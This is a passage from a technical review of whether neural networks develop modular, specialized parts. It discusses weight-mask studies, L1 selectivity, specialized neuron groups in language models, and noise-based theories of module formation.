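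This result can be consistent with Hod and colleagues' finding that lesioning a cluster of neurons hardly ever damaged some classes much more than others, because a weight can be specific to a class even when the neurons at its two ends are not. Suppose one neuron is active only for airplanes and birds, and a neuron in the next layer affects the network's answer only for airplanes and trucks. The connection between them matters only for airplanes, so removing it would damage one class, while removing either neuron would damage two.

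The search methods also differed. The masks could include weights from every feature layer and were trained with the class labels, whereas Hod and colleagues formed clusters without labels and removed neurons from one layer at a time. A network could therefore have a complete set of weights for each class but no cluster of neurons that corresponds to a class.

### Specialization without reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks use different weights for different functions but don't reuse weights when the same function is needed in different places. Whether two sub-tasks shared weights seemed to depend more on having the same inputs and outputs than on being the same operation. The network then has to learn each copy of a function from separate examples, which wastes data.

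Their explanation is that networks are bad at routing. To reuse an adding circuit, a network must bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. But it can move data only through its weights, which also transform the data. Each pair has its own weights, which start out random, so the hidden layers receive the two pairs in different formats, and training doesn't reward making the formats match.

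Spare capacity probably also affects how much a network reuses its weights. In another experiment, an MLP learned MNIST repeatedly, with the pixels scrambled in a new way each time. A new first layer could have undone the scrambling so that the later layers could be reused, but less than 20% of the weights were shared while there were enough free ones. Sharing became common only when the free weights ran out. Unlike in ordinary training, the researchers froze the weights used for each earlier version. But they also found that networks too small for their task share more weights, so the lack of reuse may be typical only of networks with spare capacity.

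A recent robotics study fits the idea that common inputs and outputs lead tasks to share weights. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained masks on a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward whichever species an input label names. Of the weights that any task used, 98.2% were used by all the tasks and only 1.45% by a single task. About 85% of the single-task weights connected the label to the first hidden layer. But these figures could overstate the sharing, because the network hadn't learned to navigate especially well and the masks removed only a third of its weights.

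### Rules, combinations and subroutines

The claim about reuse matters more for tasks where a network should combine familiar parts in new ways. Csordás and colleagues tested this on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network translates into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets. In one set, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions appeared in combinations. If a network had a general rule for "twice", the mask would keep that rule for the other actions, and the masked network should still translate "jump twice" correctly.

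The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the full networks had learned them. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights that produce "JUMP". The researchers infer that the network had learned patterns for when to output each action, with separate weights for particular combinations. They found a similar drop on school mathematics problems when they trained the masks on easy examples and tested on hard ones.

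These results are weaker evidence than the double-addition experiment. A mask only has to keep the weights its examples need, and a general procedure can have steps that easy examples never use. A mask trained on sums that never require carrying a digit would discard the weights for carrying, and the network would then fail on sums that do require it, even if its original method was general. The masked LSTM and transformer also did better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set, so some of what they had learned transferred.

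Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Break It Down* that Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights behind particular sets of commands, but not for a subnetwork that performs one general step, such as repeating an action. Lepori and colleagues searched for such subnetworks directly. In one task, a network saw four images, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The task requires judging both whether one shape is inside the other and whether they touch, and the network was trained only on the combination.

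They trained a mask for each judgement in ResNet-50 and in BERT-Small, a small language model that did a similar task with sentences. If the network computes the judgements separately, the subnetwork for "inside" should be good at "inside" and poor at "touching", and removing it should leave the network poor at "inside" and good at "touching". The results generally fit this prediction, but unevenly. In one ResNet task, judging contact relied on a small, separable set of weights, while judging the number of shapes relied on a more diffuse set. In three of the six ResNet tests, the pattern was no stronger than in control networks with random weights.

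This shows that ordinary networks can split a task into steps and keep the steps in separable weights. It does not show reuse, because each step occurs only once in the task. Evidence of reuse comes mainly from language models, in which researchers trace circuits of connected components instead of individual weights. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the circuits for two different tasks overlap heavily. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found less overlap in a transformer that edits strings. Related operations, such as reversing and shifting, shared 36% to 42% of the components in their combined circuits, compared with 20% to 30% for most pairs.

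*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Csordás and colleagues. It compared circuits in five language models and found that calculations written in digits and in words used similar circuits, while calculating an expression and merely spelling it out used different ones. In these models, the circuits depended more on the operation than on the form of the input and output.

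The disagreement may be partly due to scale, because the components in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, each with many weights. Two tasks can share a block but use different weights inside it, just as two functions can share a neuron. Training masks on the weights inside the shared blocks would test this. Language models also receive every task through the same vocabulary, which makes routing easier than it was in double addition.

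### What an L1 penalty does to single weights

Shi and colleagues also studied individual weights in their MLP that learns five functions at once. The functions are a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), where a and b are seven-bit numbers, and each function has separate outputs. For each function, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that function's outputs. They repeated this in 30 separately trained networks.

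Next, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most to each rule. If pᵣ is the share of a selected weight's importance that belongs to rule r, its selectivity is

(Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

On this scale from 0 to 1, a weight that serves two rules equally scores 0.375. A layer's score is an average in which more important weights count more.

The researchers tracked this score during training with a gradient-based estimate, which takes less computation than the one-at-a-time test. An L1 penalty at strength 5 raised the median score in the deepest hidden block of weights from 0.277 to 0.883. The lower score corresponds roughly to a weight that serves two or three rules, and the higher score to one with about 95% of its importance on a single rule. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength gave lower selectivity in the deeper layers, and the weights selected for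 a rule performed that rule less well.

Strength 5 is less extreme than it sounds, because it corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in training and the penalty uses the average absolute weight in each layer, not the sum. Each of the 90,000 weights in the deepest hidden block adds about 0.00001 times its size to the penalty. Filan and colleagues used a factor of 0.00005, but the two studies measure error differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

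### How the selection rule affects the score

In networks trained without a penalty, selecting a fixed quarter of the weights determines the size of the subnetworks. Almost every weight has at least a small effect on every rule, so the selection returns about a quarter of the weights whether a rule needs 5% or 60% of them. Under a strong L1 penalty, most weights have no measurable effect and the selection excludes them, so the subnetworks can be much smaller.

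Second, the selection affects the selectivity score. If a weight just misses the top quarter for a rule, its importance to that rule counts as zero, which makes the weight look more specialized than it is. Smaller selections also overlap less, which raises the score. If each rule's weights were a random quarter of the layer, all equally important, the score would be about 0.51, well above the 0.277 measured without a penalty. With a random 5% for each rule, it would be about 0.88, almost exactly the score under L1.

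Part of the rise from 0.277 to 0.883 probably comes from smaller selections, but the L1 result isn't just an artefact. The rules in a sparse network have to use the few weights that survived, and random selections from such a small pool would overlap a lot. The unpenalized networks also scored below the level for random quarters, so their rules did rely on many of the same weights. A fairer baseline would shuffle each rule's selection among the surviving weights.

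Running the network with only one rule's weights gives better evidence. It preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and lowered accuracy on the others. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of correct bits, and guessing gets about half of them right, so accuracy on the other rules could not have fallen to zero. A related experiment counted one rule more heavily in training. In the clearest cases, a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own rule was 16 to 19 percentage points above its average on the others.

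Shi and colleagues also tested whether these parts could be reused. They fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). With no further training, the combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule at L1 strengths of 5 and 10. But the researchers rounded the intermediate answer to clean bits and placed it at the right inputs themselves. The result therefore fits well with Csordás and colleagues' explanation, because the parts could be reused once something else moved the data between them. The experiment doesn't show that the full network had been using its addition weights to compute a(a + b).

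### Why L1 can look harmful on the n-cut

L1 regularization makes individual weights more specialized here, but image classifiers trained with it had much higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies. One reason is that the shuffled copies probably break into small detached groups. Another is that the n-cut doesn't measure what the weights do.

For example, suppose a network has four equal weights, connecting each of the inputs a and b to each of the outputs c and d. Output c is used for one task and output d for another. Each weight is then used for exactly one task, so selectivity is perfect. But the weights for both tasks start from the same inputs, so even the best division into two clusters has an n-cut of 1, with half of each cluster's edge weight leading out of it.

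The tasks also differ, since an image classifier has one task, whereas Shi and colleagues' network has five rules with separate outputs, which a penalty on connections could separate. The closest comparison in the n-cut experiments is the MLP that computes polynomials of two numbers. For that task, the n-cuts of pruned networks trained with L1 fell furthest below those of their shuffled copies. Computing both scores on the same networks would show whether L1 concentrates the weights for each rule in separate groups of neurons or leaves the rules using shared neurons.

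## Specialized groups of neurons in language models

Language models contain small sets of neurons that matter far more for some abilities than for others. The evidence is strongest for grammar and for formal reasoning such as arithmetic, and weakest for reasoning about other people. Nearly all the evidence comes from measuring neurons' activity and from lesioning them, because transformers' weights show only slight clustering.

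Evidence that groups of neurons are specialized comes from comparing them with random groups or testing the effect of removing them, because finding groups is not enough, just as it isn't for clusters in the weights.

### Neurons in a transformer

Besides attention, each block of a transformer has an MLP, usually called its feed-forward part. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the weights, and most studies of specialized neurons look at their hidden neurons. Leaving out biases, a feed-forward part computes

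output = Σᵢ σ(rᵢ · x) wᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the word, and rᵢ and wᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. The output is a sum with one term per neuron, so we can group the neurons in any way and add up the groups' outputs to get the same result. Because this works for any grouping, it isn't evidence that the layer has natural parts.

### Few neurons at a time

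Some language models have feed-forward layers made of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each input. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) converted ordinary models to this form after training. They had noticed that few neurons are active at once. In T5-Large, a model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons.

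The researchers divided each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons, which gave 128 groups per layer in T5-Large. The most successful grouping method linked neurons in a graph by how often and how strongly they were active together, then cut the graph into equal parts. A small extra network predicted which groups an input would activate most, and the model skipped the rest. The T5 models kept more than 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward weights.

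This method always produces groups, and the researchers made them equal in size to speed up computation. However, they included a random baseline. The table shows T5-Large's accuracy when it used 20% of its feed-forward neurons for each input.

| Groups | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons in use) | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Neurons active together | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
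| Random neurons | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |

Random groups kept 92% to 98% of the original accuracy. Grouping the neurons sensibly added only one to four percentage points, so most of the result comes from sparse activity and a good router. When the researchers picked groups by their true rather than predicted activity, the advantage over random groups shrank to less than two points.

The groups also showed a hint of specialization. In the smallest T5 model, some groups were used for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. The inputs that activated a rarely used group tended to resemble one another.

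### Do the groups have functions?

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), an overlapping team (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues) tested whether such groups have different functions. They used 576 sets of yes-or-no questions. Most were about which of two meanings a word had, 39 were about whether a certain kind of fact was true, and eight came from standard classification tasks. For each set, they scored every neuron in T5 by how well its activation alone predicted the answer, and kept the highest-scoring 1% in each layer.

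They then split each layer into 16 groups with the earlier method. They counted a group as functional if it had more of the best neurons for one type of question than expected by chance (p < 0.001). The table shows the share of groups that were functional.

| Type of question | Untrained T5, random groups | Trained T5, random groups | Trained T5, groups from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 1.6% | 25.2% | 33.8% |
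| Facts | 0.1% | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Classification tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.0% |

Even random groups of neurons in the trained model often passed the test, because it treats the sets of questions as independent although the same neurons are often good at several of them. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which differ clearly for facts and tasks and modestly for word meanings.

Part of that difference comes from the method itself, which groups neurons that are expected to be active together. Neurons with similar activity will predict the same answers, so groups of nearly identical neurons, of the kind Lange and colleagues suspected in image classifiers, would produce the same table.

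A further test added random noise to groups in the last four layers, with each layer now split into 96 groups. Disturbing the 10% of groups that best predicted the answers on four tasks cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Disturbing more than 6% of the groups did more harm than disturbing an equal number of the best individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in a group work together. The harm also extended to five tasks that were not used to choose the groups, so these groups seem to serve classification in general. The test therefore shows that the groups are important, but it is poor evidence that they have separate functions.

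The researchers also trained T5 from scratch to see when the groups took on their roles. They ranked the groups by how well each group predicted each kind of answer, then compared the rankings across successive saved copies of the model. The correlation between rankings in one copy and the next reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups, but only after about 75% for single neurons. Averaging over many neurons makes the results steadier, but it can't fully explain this difference, because random groups also settled later than the groups found by the method. The researchers infer that training first forms a coarse structure and then fills in the details. However, a high correlation between successive copies shows only that the rankings were changing slowly, and slow changes can still add up over the remaining 85% of training.

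More recent methods can build in separation even more directly. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped neurons in the Qwen2.5 models with an algorithm that searches for groups whose neurons are active together and that are distinct from one another. The method may be useful for exploring a model, but finding well-separated groups this way is weak evidence that the model has modules, because the algorithm optimizes for separation.

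### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to meaningless strings. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure, called a localizer, to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their units were the individual numbers that each block passes to the next, rather than hidden neurons. A Llama 3 model with 32 blocks has 131,072 of these units. The researchers ranked them by how reliably each responded more to sentences than to non-words.

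Some units will rank highest in any model, so lesions are the better test of whether the top units matter. In ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, the researchers set the top units to zero and measured performance on three collections of language tests. As a control, they three times removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, compared with 0.1 for random units.

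The result held in all ten models. After a lesion of the top 1% of units, the five models shown as examples could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", but four of them still completed it perfectly after random lesions. The language units also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code, which suggests that they are not just active all the time.

It is less clear that these units serve language alone. Every task reaches a language model as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't understand any question without its language units. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic largely intact, but the lesions in these models could not show a comparable separation.

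Specialization can be narrower than language as a whole. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama-3 linked to particular parts of speech. Removing the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. The comparison with random neurons shows that the key neurons matter, but not whether removing the verb neurons leaves nouns unaffected.

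### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the same approach on two other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, they compared responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or signs. Removing the top 1% of units did more damage than removing random units in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

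Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* with 11 language models and five models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effect of removing the top 1% of units with that of removing 15 random sets and the units that had responded least. Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least responsive units did significantly more harm than removing the top units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing units chosen for arithmetic did more harm than removing units chosen for theory of mind.

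Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the finding on language, so these failures don't undermine it. The failures also don't rule out specialized neurons for reasoning, because a unit can respond strongly to a kind of problem without affecting the answer, and ten stories are a small sample for choosing among hundreds of thousands of units.

### Neurons that related tasks share

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing neurons for their influence on the answer. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score of each hidden feed-forward neuron was

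score of neuron i = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model towards the right answer. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and that difference affects the output.

For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They then removed one task's neurons and tested the model on another task. The table gives averages over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, with losses in percentage points of accuracy.

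| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The control used neurons important for other domains rather than random neurons, which makes it a stricter test of specialization because the control neurons also matter to the model. Overall, the overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them, and lesions lowered performance by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. All six models showed this pattern. The lesion effect was not statistically significant for social reasoning, which is consistent with the earlier difficulty with theory of mind.

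The overall loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs. When the domains are weighted equally, the average loss is about 19 points.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two sets have about 23% of their neurons in common, so roughly three-quarters of a task's top neurons are not among the top neurons of another task in the same domain. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The four domains therefore look like partly overlapping groups, with more sharing within domains than between them.

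The contrast also depends on looking only at the most influential neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. The researchers repeated the lesions at that size in only one model, where the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points.

The size of the loss also depends on the kind of lesion. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem, which removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they instead set the neurons to zero in the same model, the within-domain loss fell from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning and from 19.6 to 8.5 for language. Losses within domains were still larger than losses between them.

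Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which might make them share neurons regardless of what the model computes. To check, the researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, and again by several measures of similarity between the prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the neuron clusters scored 0.78 for agreement with the four domains, and the best prompt-based clusters scored 0.39. The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found that only the language tasks separated from the others. GPT-2 is a weak control, though, because it usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair, and a method that relies on the difference between the two problems can detect little in such a model.

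The prompt format is another possible explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and the scores come from the last position before the answer, where neurons that handle the template or the type of answer would be active. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, so comparing them with the seven physical tasks would show how much the format contributes without new experiments.

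### Abilities that share the same parts

How separate two tasks look also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in several language models, once with large components and once with single neurons. In the Gemma-2 models, under one method of finding circuits, any two tasks shared between 62% and 100% of their components. Once the circuits included at least 5% of the components, removing another task's circuit generally hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. The neurons never overlapped by more than 12%. Tasks can therefore use the same components but depend on different neurons inside them.

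There is also disagreement about whether language models have a single language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found circuits for five tasks that test the rules of language and five that test its use, such as reasoning. The circuits for the rules did not overlap especially strongly with one another, which counts against a single network. However, they were better at performing one another's tasks, so they had something in common that the overlap did not show.

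The choice of tasks may explain why Han and colleagues found a more unified language domain. Six of their eight language tasks come from one collection of grammatical tests, and three of those test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". Closely related tasks may well share neurons, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports for agreement.

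Some neurons seem to matter for every task tested. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) listed the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and found that some neurons were on all seven lists. The researchers then removed these shared neurons from the lists. In three models, suppressing a task's remaining neurons lowered accuracy on that task and left the others largely unaffected. One of the three, GPT-OSS-20B, has built-in experts, so only the two Gemma models provide evidence about ordinary training. Removing the shared neurons also made the tasks more likely to look separate, though suppressing the remaining neurons could still have lowered accuracy on other tasks.

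The most direct evidence that skills are distributed across a language model comes from further training. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) linked skills to particular parts of language models and then trained only the parts relevant to a skill. This gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random parts of the same size. If a skill were confined to one part, training that part should have helped more. But the result doesn't rule out localized skills, because training may be able to build or adjust a skill almost anywhere in a large network, wherever the skill was before.

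### Clusters of features are not clusters of neurons

Many researchers now use features instead of neurons as the basic unit. These features are directions in a layer's activation space, found by a sparse autoencoder. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. They used about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters.

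The researchers recorded which features were active in the same 256-token stretches of 50,000 documents (a token is a word or part of one). They then used spectral clustering to group the features by how strongly their occurrences correlated. With three clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics, one on short messages and dialogue, and one on scientific papers. Because the researchers had chosen the number of clusters themselves, they tested whether the clusters matched the features' directions, which the clustering had not used.

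Li and colleagues clustered the features again by direction alone. The new clusters matched the original ones better than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's cluster from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out chance, but with thousands of features, even a loose match would be many standard deviations from random.

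Clusters of features need not correspond to clusters of neurons, because each feature can involve every unit in the layer. For example, a layer with four units might have two features for mathematics at (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0.8), and two for dialogue at (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −0.8). The features form two tight clusters, because each pair points in almost the same direction and the two pairs are nearly at right angles. But every feature uses all four units, so no division of the units would separate mathematics from dialogue, and removing any one unit would damage all four features. To remove mathematics and leave dialogue mostly intact, a researcher would have to remove a direction, as Saha and colleagues did in their recurrent networks. Li and colleagues removed neither units nor directions, so it remains unknown whether their clusters have separate functions in the model.

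## Theories of why training would produce clusters

Ordinary training does not reward a network for dividing into parts, so any clusters must be a by-product of something else. Researchers have suggested that the cause could be noisy neurons, penalties on activity or connections, or goals that change over time. Most of these ideas come from neuroscience or evolutionary biology, and ordinary training may not involve anything like these causes. There is also an argument that training should not produce modules at all.

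### Why modules should be rare

Qian, Liang and Fiete make this argument in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a randomly generated curve that depends on only one input. The network is an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. In a fully modular solution, each curve has its own neurons. If each curve has eight neurons in every hidden layer, 768 of the 1,024 weights between one hidden layer and the next have to be zero.

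Non-modular solutions only have to give the right answers, so an early layer can mix the four inputs in almost any way, as long as later layers separate them again. Modular solutions are therefore a vanishingly small fraction of all solutions.

Rarity alone does not settle the matter, because training does not pick solutions at random. The argument also needs training to have no preference for the rare ones. For an L2 penalty, we can check this in a small linear network that copies input a to output e and input b to output f, through hidden neurons c and d. The unmixed solution has four weights of 1, along the paths a–c–e and b–d–f. The mixed solution rotates the hidden signals by 45 degrees:

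c = 0.71a + 0.71b and d = 0.71a − 0.71b

The output weights undo the rotation, with e = 0.71c + 0.71d and f = 0.71c − 0.71d. Both networks compute the same function, and each has squared weights that add up to 4. But the unmixed network splits into two separate paths with an n-cut of 0, while the best division of the mixed one has an n-cut of 1. An L2 penalty therefore does not favor the modular version.

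An L1 penalty is lower for the unmixed network, whose absolute weights add up to 4, than for the mixed one, whose absolute weights add up to 5.66. But when Qian and colleagues trained linear networks with an L1 penalty, the connections became sparse but not modular.

The rotation argument is exact only for linear networks. Because ReLUs set negative signals to zero, rotating the hidden signals of a ReLU network generally changes what it computes. The argument still explains fairly well why most of the edge weight in trained networks runs between clusters, and why L2 penalties have irregular effects. It does not explain why small MLPs trained with no penalty are slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

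### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can break the tie between mixed and unmixed solutions. The firing of biological neurons is noisy, and the noise tends to be larger when a neuron is more active. Qian and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to each hidden neuron during training. For a neuron with activation h, the noise had a mean of zero and a variance of

σ²|h|^α

With α = 0, the noise has the same variance at every level of activation. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to the activation, as in a Poisson process. With α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to the activation.

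The researchers then grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their absolute incoming weights. They used the eigenvalues of a normalized graph Laplacian, which has one eigenvalue of zero for each fully separate group. Four eigenvalues near 0, with the rest near 1, would indicate one group per curve. Networks with α = 1 and α = 2 showed this pattern, but networks with α = 0 did not. A linear network without biases, trained to copy its four inputs, also failed to form modules, even with α = 2.

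The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. If hidden neuron i has noise ηᵢ, the error it adds to output j is wⱼᵢηᵢ, where wⱼᵢ is the weight between them. The noise has a mean of zero, so it does not shift the output on average, but it does raise the expected squared error. Noise in different neurons is independent, so the products of different noise terms average to zero and only the squares remain:

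extra loss = σ² Σⱼᵢ wⱼᵢ² |hᵢ|^α

With α = 0, the extra loss doesn't depend on the activations. It is an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, and this penalty is the same for mixed and unmixed solutions. With a larger α, a network can lower the extra loss by keeping neurons with strong outgoing weights less active.

The small copying network shows why this favours modules only when the neurons are non-linear. Suppose a and b are each −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. To pass its signal through a ReLU intact, a hidden neuron needs a bias large enough to keep its sum from going negative. An unmixed neuron needs a bias of 1, while a mixed neuron needs 1.41 because a and b can push its sum down at the same time. The larger bias makes the mixed neuron more active on average and therefore noisier.

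| Noise | Hidden neurons | Extra loss, unmixed | Extra loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | ReLU | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| α = 1 | ReLU | 2σ² | 2.83σ² |
| α = 2 | ReLU | 4σ² | 6σ² |
| α = 2 | linear, no bias | 2σ² | 2σ² |

Mixing is a greater disadvantage in exactly the two cases that match the networks with modules in the experiment. This account is a simplification, because the real networks had to learn curves and used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals instead of removing them.

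Qian and colleagues also trained networks without noise, using a version of the formula summed over the layers as a penalty. The same clusters appeared, so the extra loss, rather than the randomness itself, seems to produce them. The effect was weaker with activation functions that level off for large inputs, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

The first of two limits on this explanation is accuracy. In small networks with α = 2, more noise made the clusters clearer but also increased the error on new data, even when the noise was switched off for the test. The main experiments used σ = 0.1, which was close to the best compromise.

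The second limit is the amount of training data. A network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only if it has training examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. The researchers estimate that the number of examples required grows roughly as D·mᴰ, where D is the number of independent inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input. With m = 5, four inputs would take about 2,500 examples and six would take about 94,000. Their experiments showed the same exponential growth. An image has hundreds of pixels, so if the estimate applied to each pixel, no dataset would be large enough. Any modules in image classifiers must depend on a simpler kind of structure.

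### Dropout as noise

Dropout is the nearest thing to this kind of noise in ordinary training. Most software divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, to keep the average the same. A neuron with activation h therefore outputs 0 with probability p and h/(1 − p) otherwise. The variance of the resulting noise is

p·h² + (1 − p)·(h/(1 − p) − h)² = h²·p/(1 − p)

This is the α = 2 form, with σ² = p/(1 − p). Qian and colleagues make the same link for dropout without rescaling and report that networks trained with 5% dropout developed modular connections.

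Dropout is also much stronger than the noise in their main experiments. A dropout rate of one half, which Filan and colleagues used for their MLPs, gives noise with a variance of h². The main noise experiments used a variance of only 0.01h², which corresponds to a dropout rate of about 1%. So if activity-dependent noise produces modules, the dropout in the weight-graph studies was easily strong enough to do so. However, the formula for the extra loss is exact only for squared error and a linear output layer, and image classifiers normally use a different loss function.

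The theory gives a reason why dropout might increase clusterability, but it predicts modules only when the task has independent parts. Recognizing a single digit has no obvious independent parts, yet dropout widened the gap in clusterability between MNIST networks and their shuffled copies. Some other effect of noise may therefore be responsible.

### Noise also favours copies

Suppose a neuron has activation h and a single outgoing weight w. Its noise adds σ²w²|h|^α to the loss. We can replace it with k copies that have the same incoming weights, and give each copy an outgoing weight of w/k. The next layer receives the same total signal, but the extra loss is now

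k · σ²(w/k)²|h|^α = σ²w²|h|^α / k

Four copies reduce the loss from noise to a quarter because their independent errors partly cancel out. This works for every value of α, including zero, and doesn't require the task to have parts. Noise therefore favours copies whenever the network has spare neurons, but modules only under special conditions.

L2 penalties on activity and weights do not discourage copying. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, produce the same output with the same total squared activity and squared weights. These copies still reduce the extra loss from dropout to a quarter. An L1 penalty on the weights does discourage copying, because four copies with half the weights double the sum of absolute weights.

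The copying argument supports Lange and colleagues' suggestion that dropout creates groups of near-duplicate neurons. It also explains why dropout can raise clusterability on a task with no separate parts. Pressure from dropout can therefore produce either modules or redundancy.

In the noise experiment, a first-layer neuron that reads only one input has the same pattern of incoming weights as every other neuron that reads only that input, so the clustering method groups them whether or not they are copies. These groups are real modules because each belongs to a separate curve. Within a group, some neurons may be near-copies that reduce noise, while others have different biases and help to shape the curve.

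The paired-image tasks could help distinguish these two effects. If dropout mainly produces modules, it should widen the gap between networks and their shuffled versions much more for two unrelated digits than for two digits of the same class. If it mainly produces copies, the gap should widen by similar amounts in both tasks.

### The cost of activity and the range of the data

A network can also pay for activity directly. Whittington and colleagues started from two facts about biological neurons, which are that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing uses energy. They proved that, in a simple linear model with independent factors, the representation with the lowest energy has at most one factor per neuron. The reason is the one in the copying network, where a mixed neuron needs a larger bias to stay above zero. (The published version of a second theorem, about networks that see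 only mixtures of the factors, left out assumptions it needs. The researchers have since corrected it.)

In simulations, networks with non-negative activations and penalties on both activity and weights developed a separate group of neurons for each of six factors. Removing any one of these constraints produced neurons that responded to more than one factor. When the inputs were non-linear functions of the factors, only the later layers separated the factors.

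Ordinary training usually meets only some of these conditions. ReLUs keep activations nonnegative, and weight decay penalizes large weights, but most networks have no penalty on activity. The theory therefore does not predict modules in a typical network trained with weight decay alone. Dropout comes closer to meeting the conditions because it adds a penalty on squared activity multiplied by squared outgoing weights.

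The data also matter. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when separate neurons are cheaper without assuming that the factors are independent. In the simplest case, two uncorrelated factors have a mean of zero. If separate neurons for them need biases of b₁ and b₂, and one mixed neuron with the same weights needs a bias of b, separate neurons use less energy when

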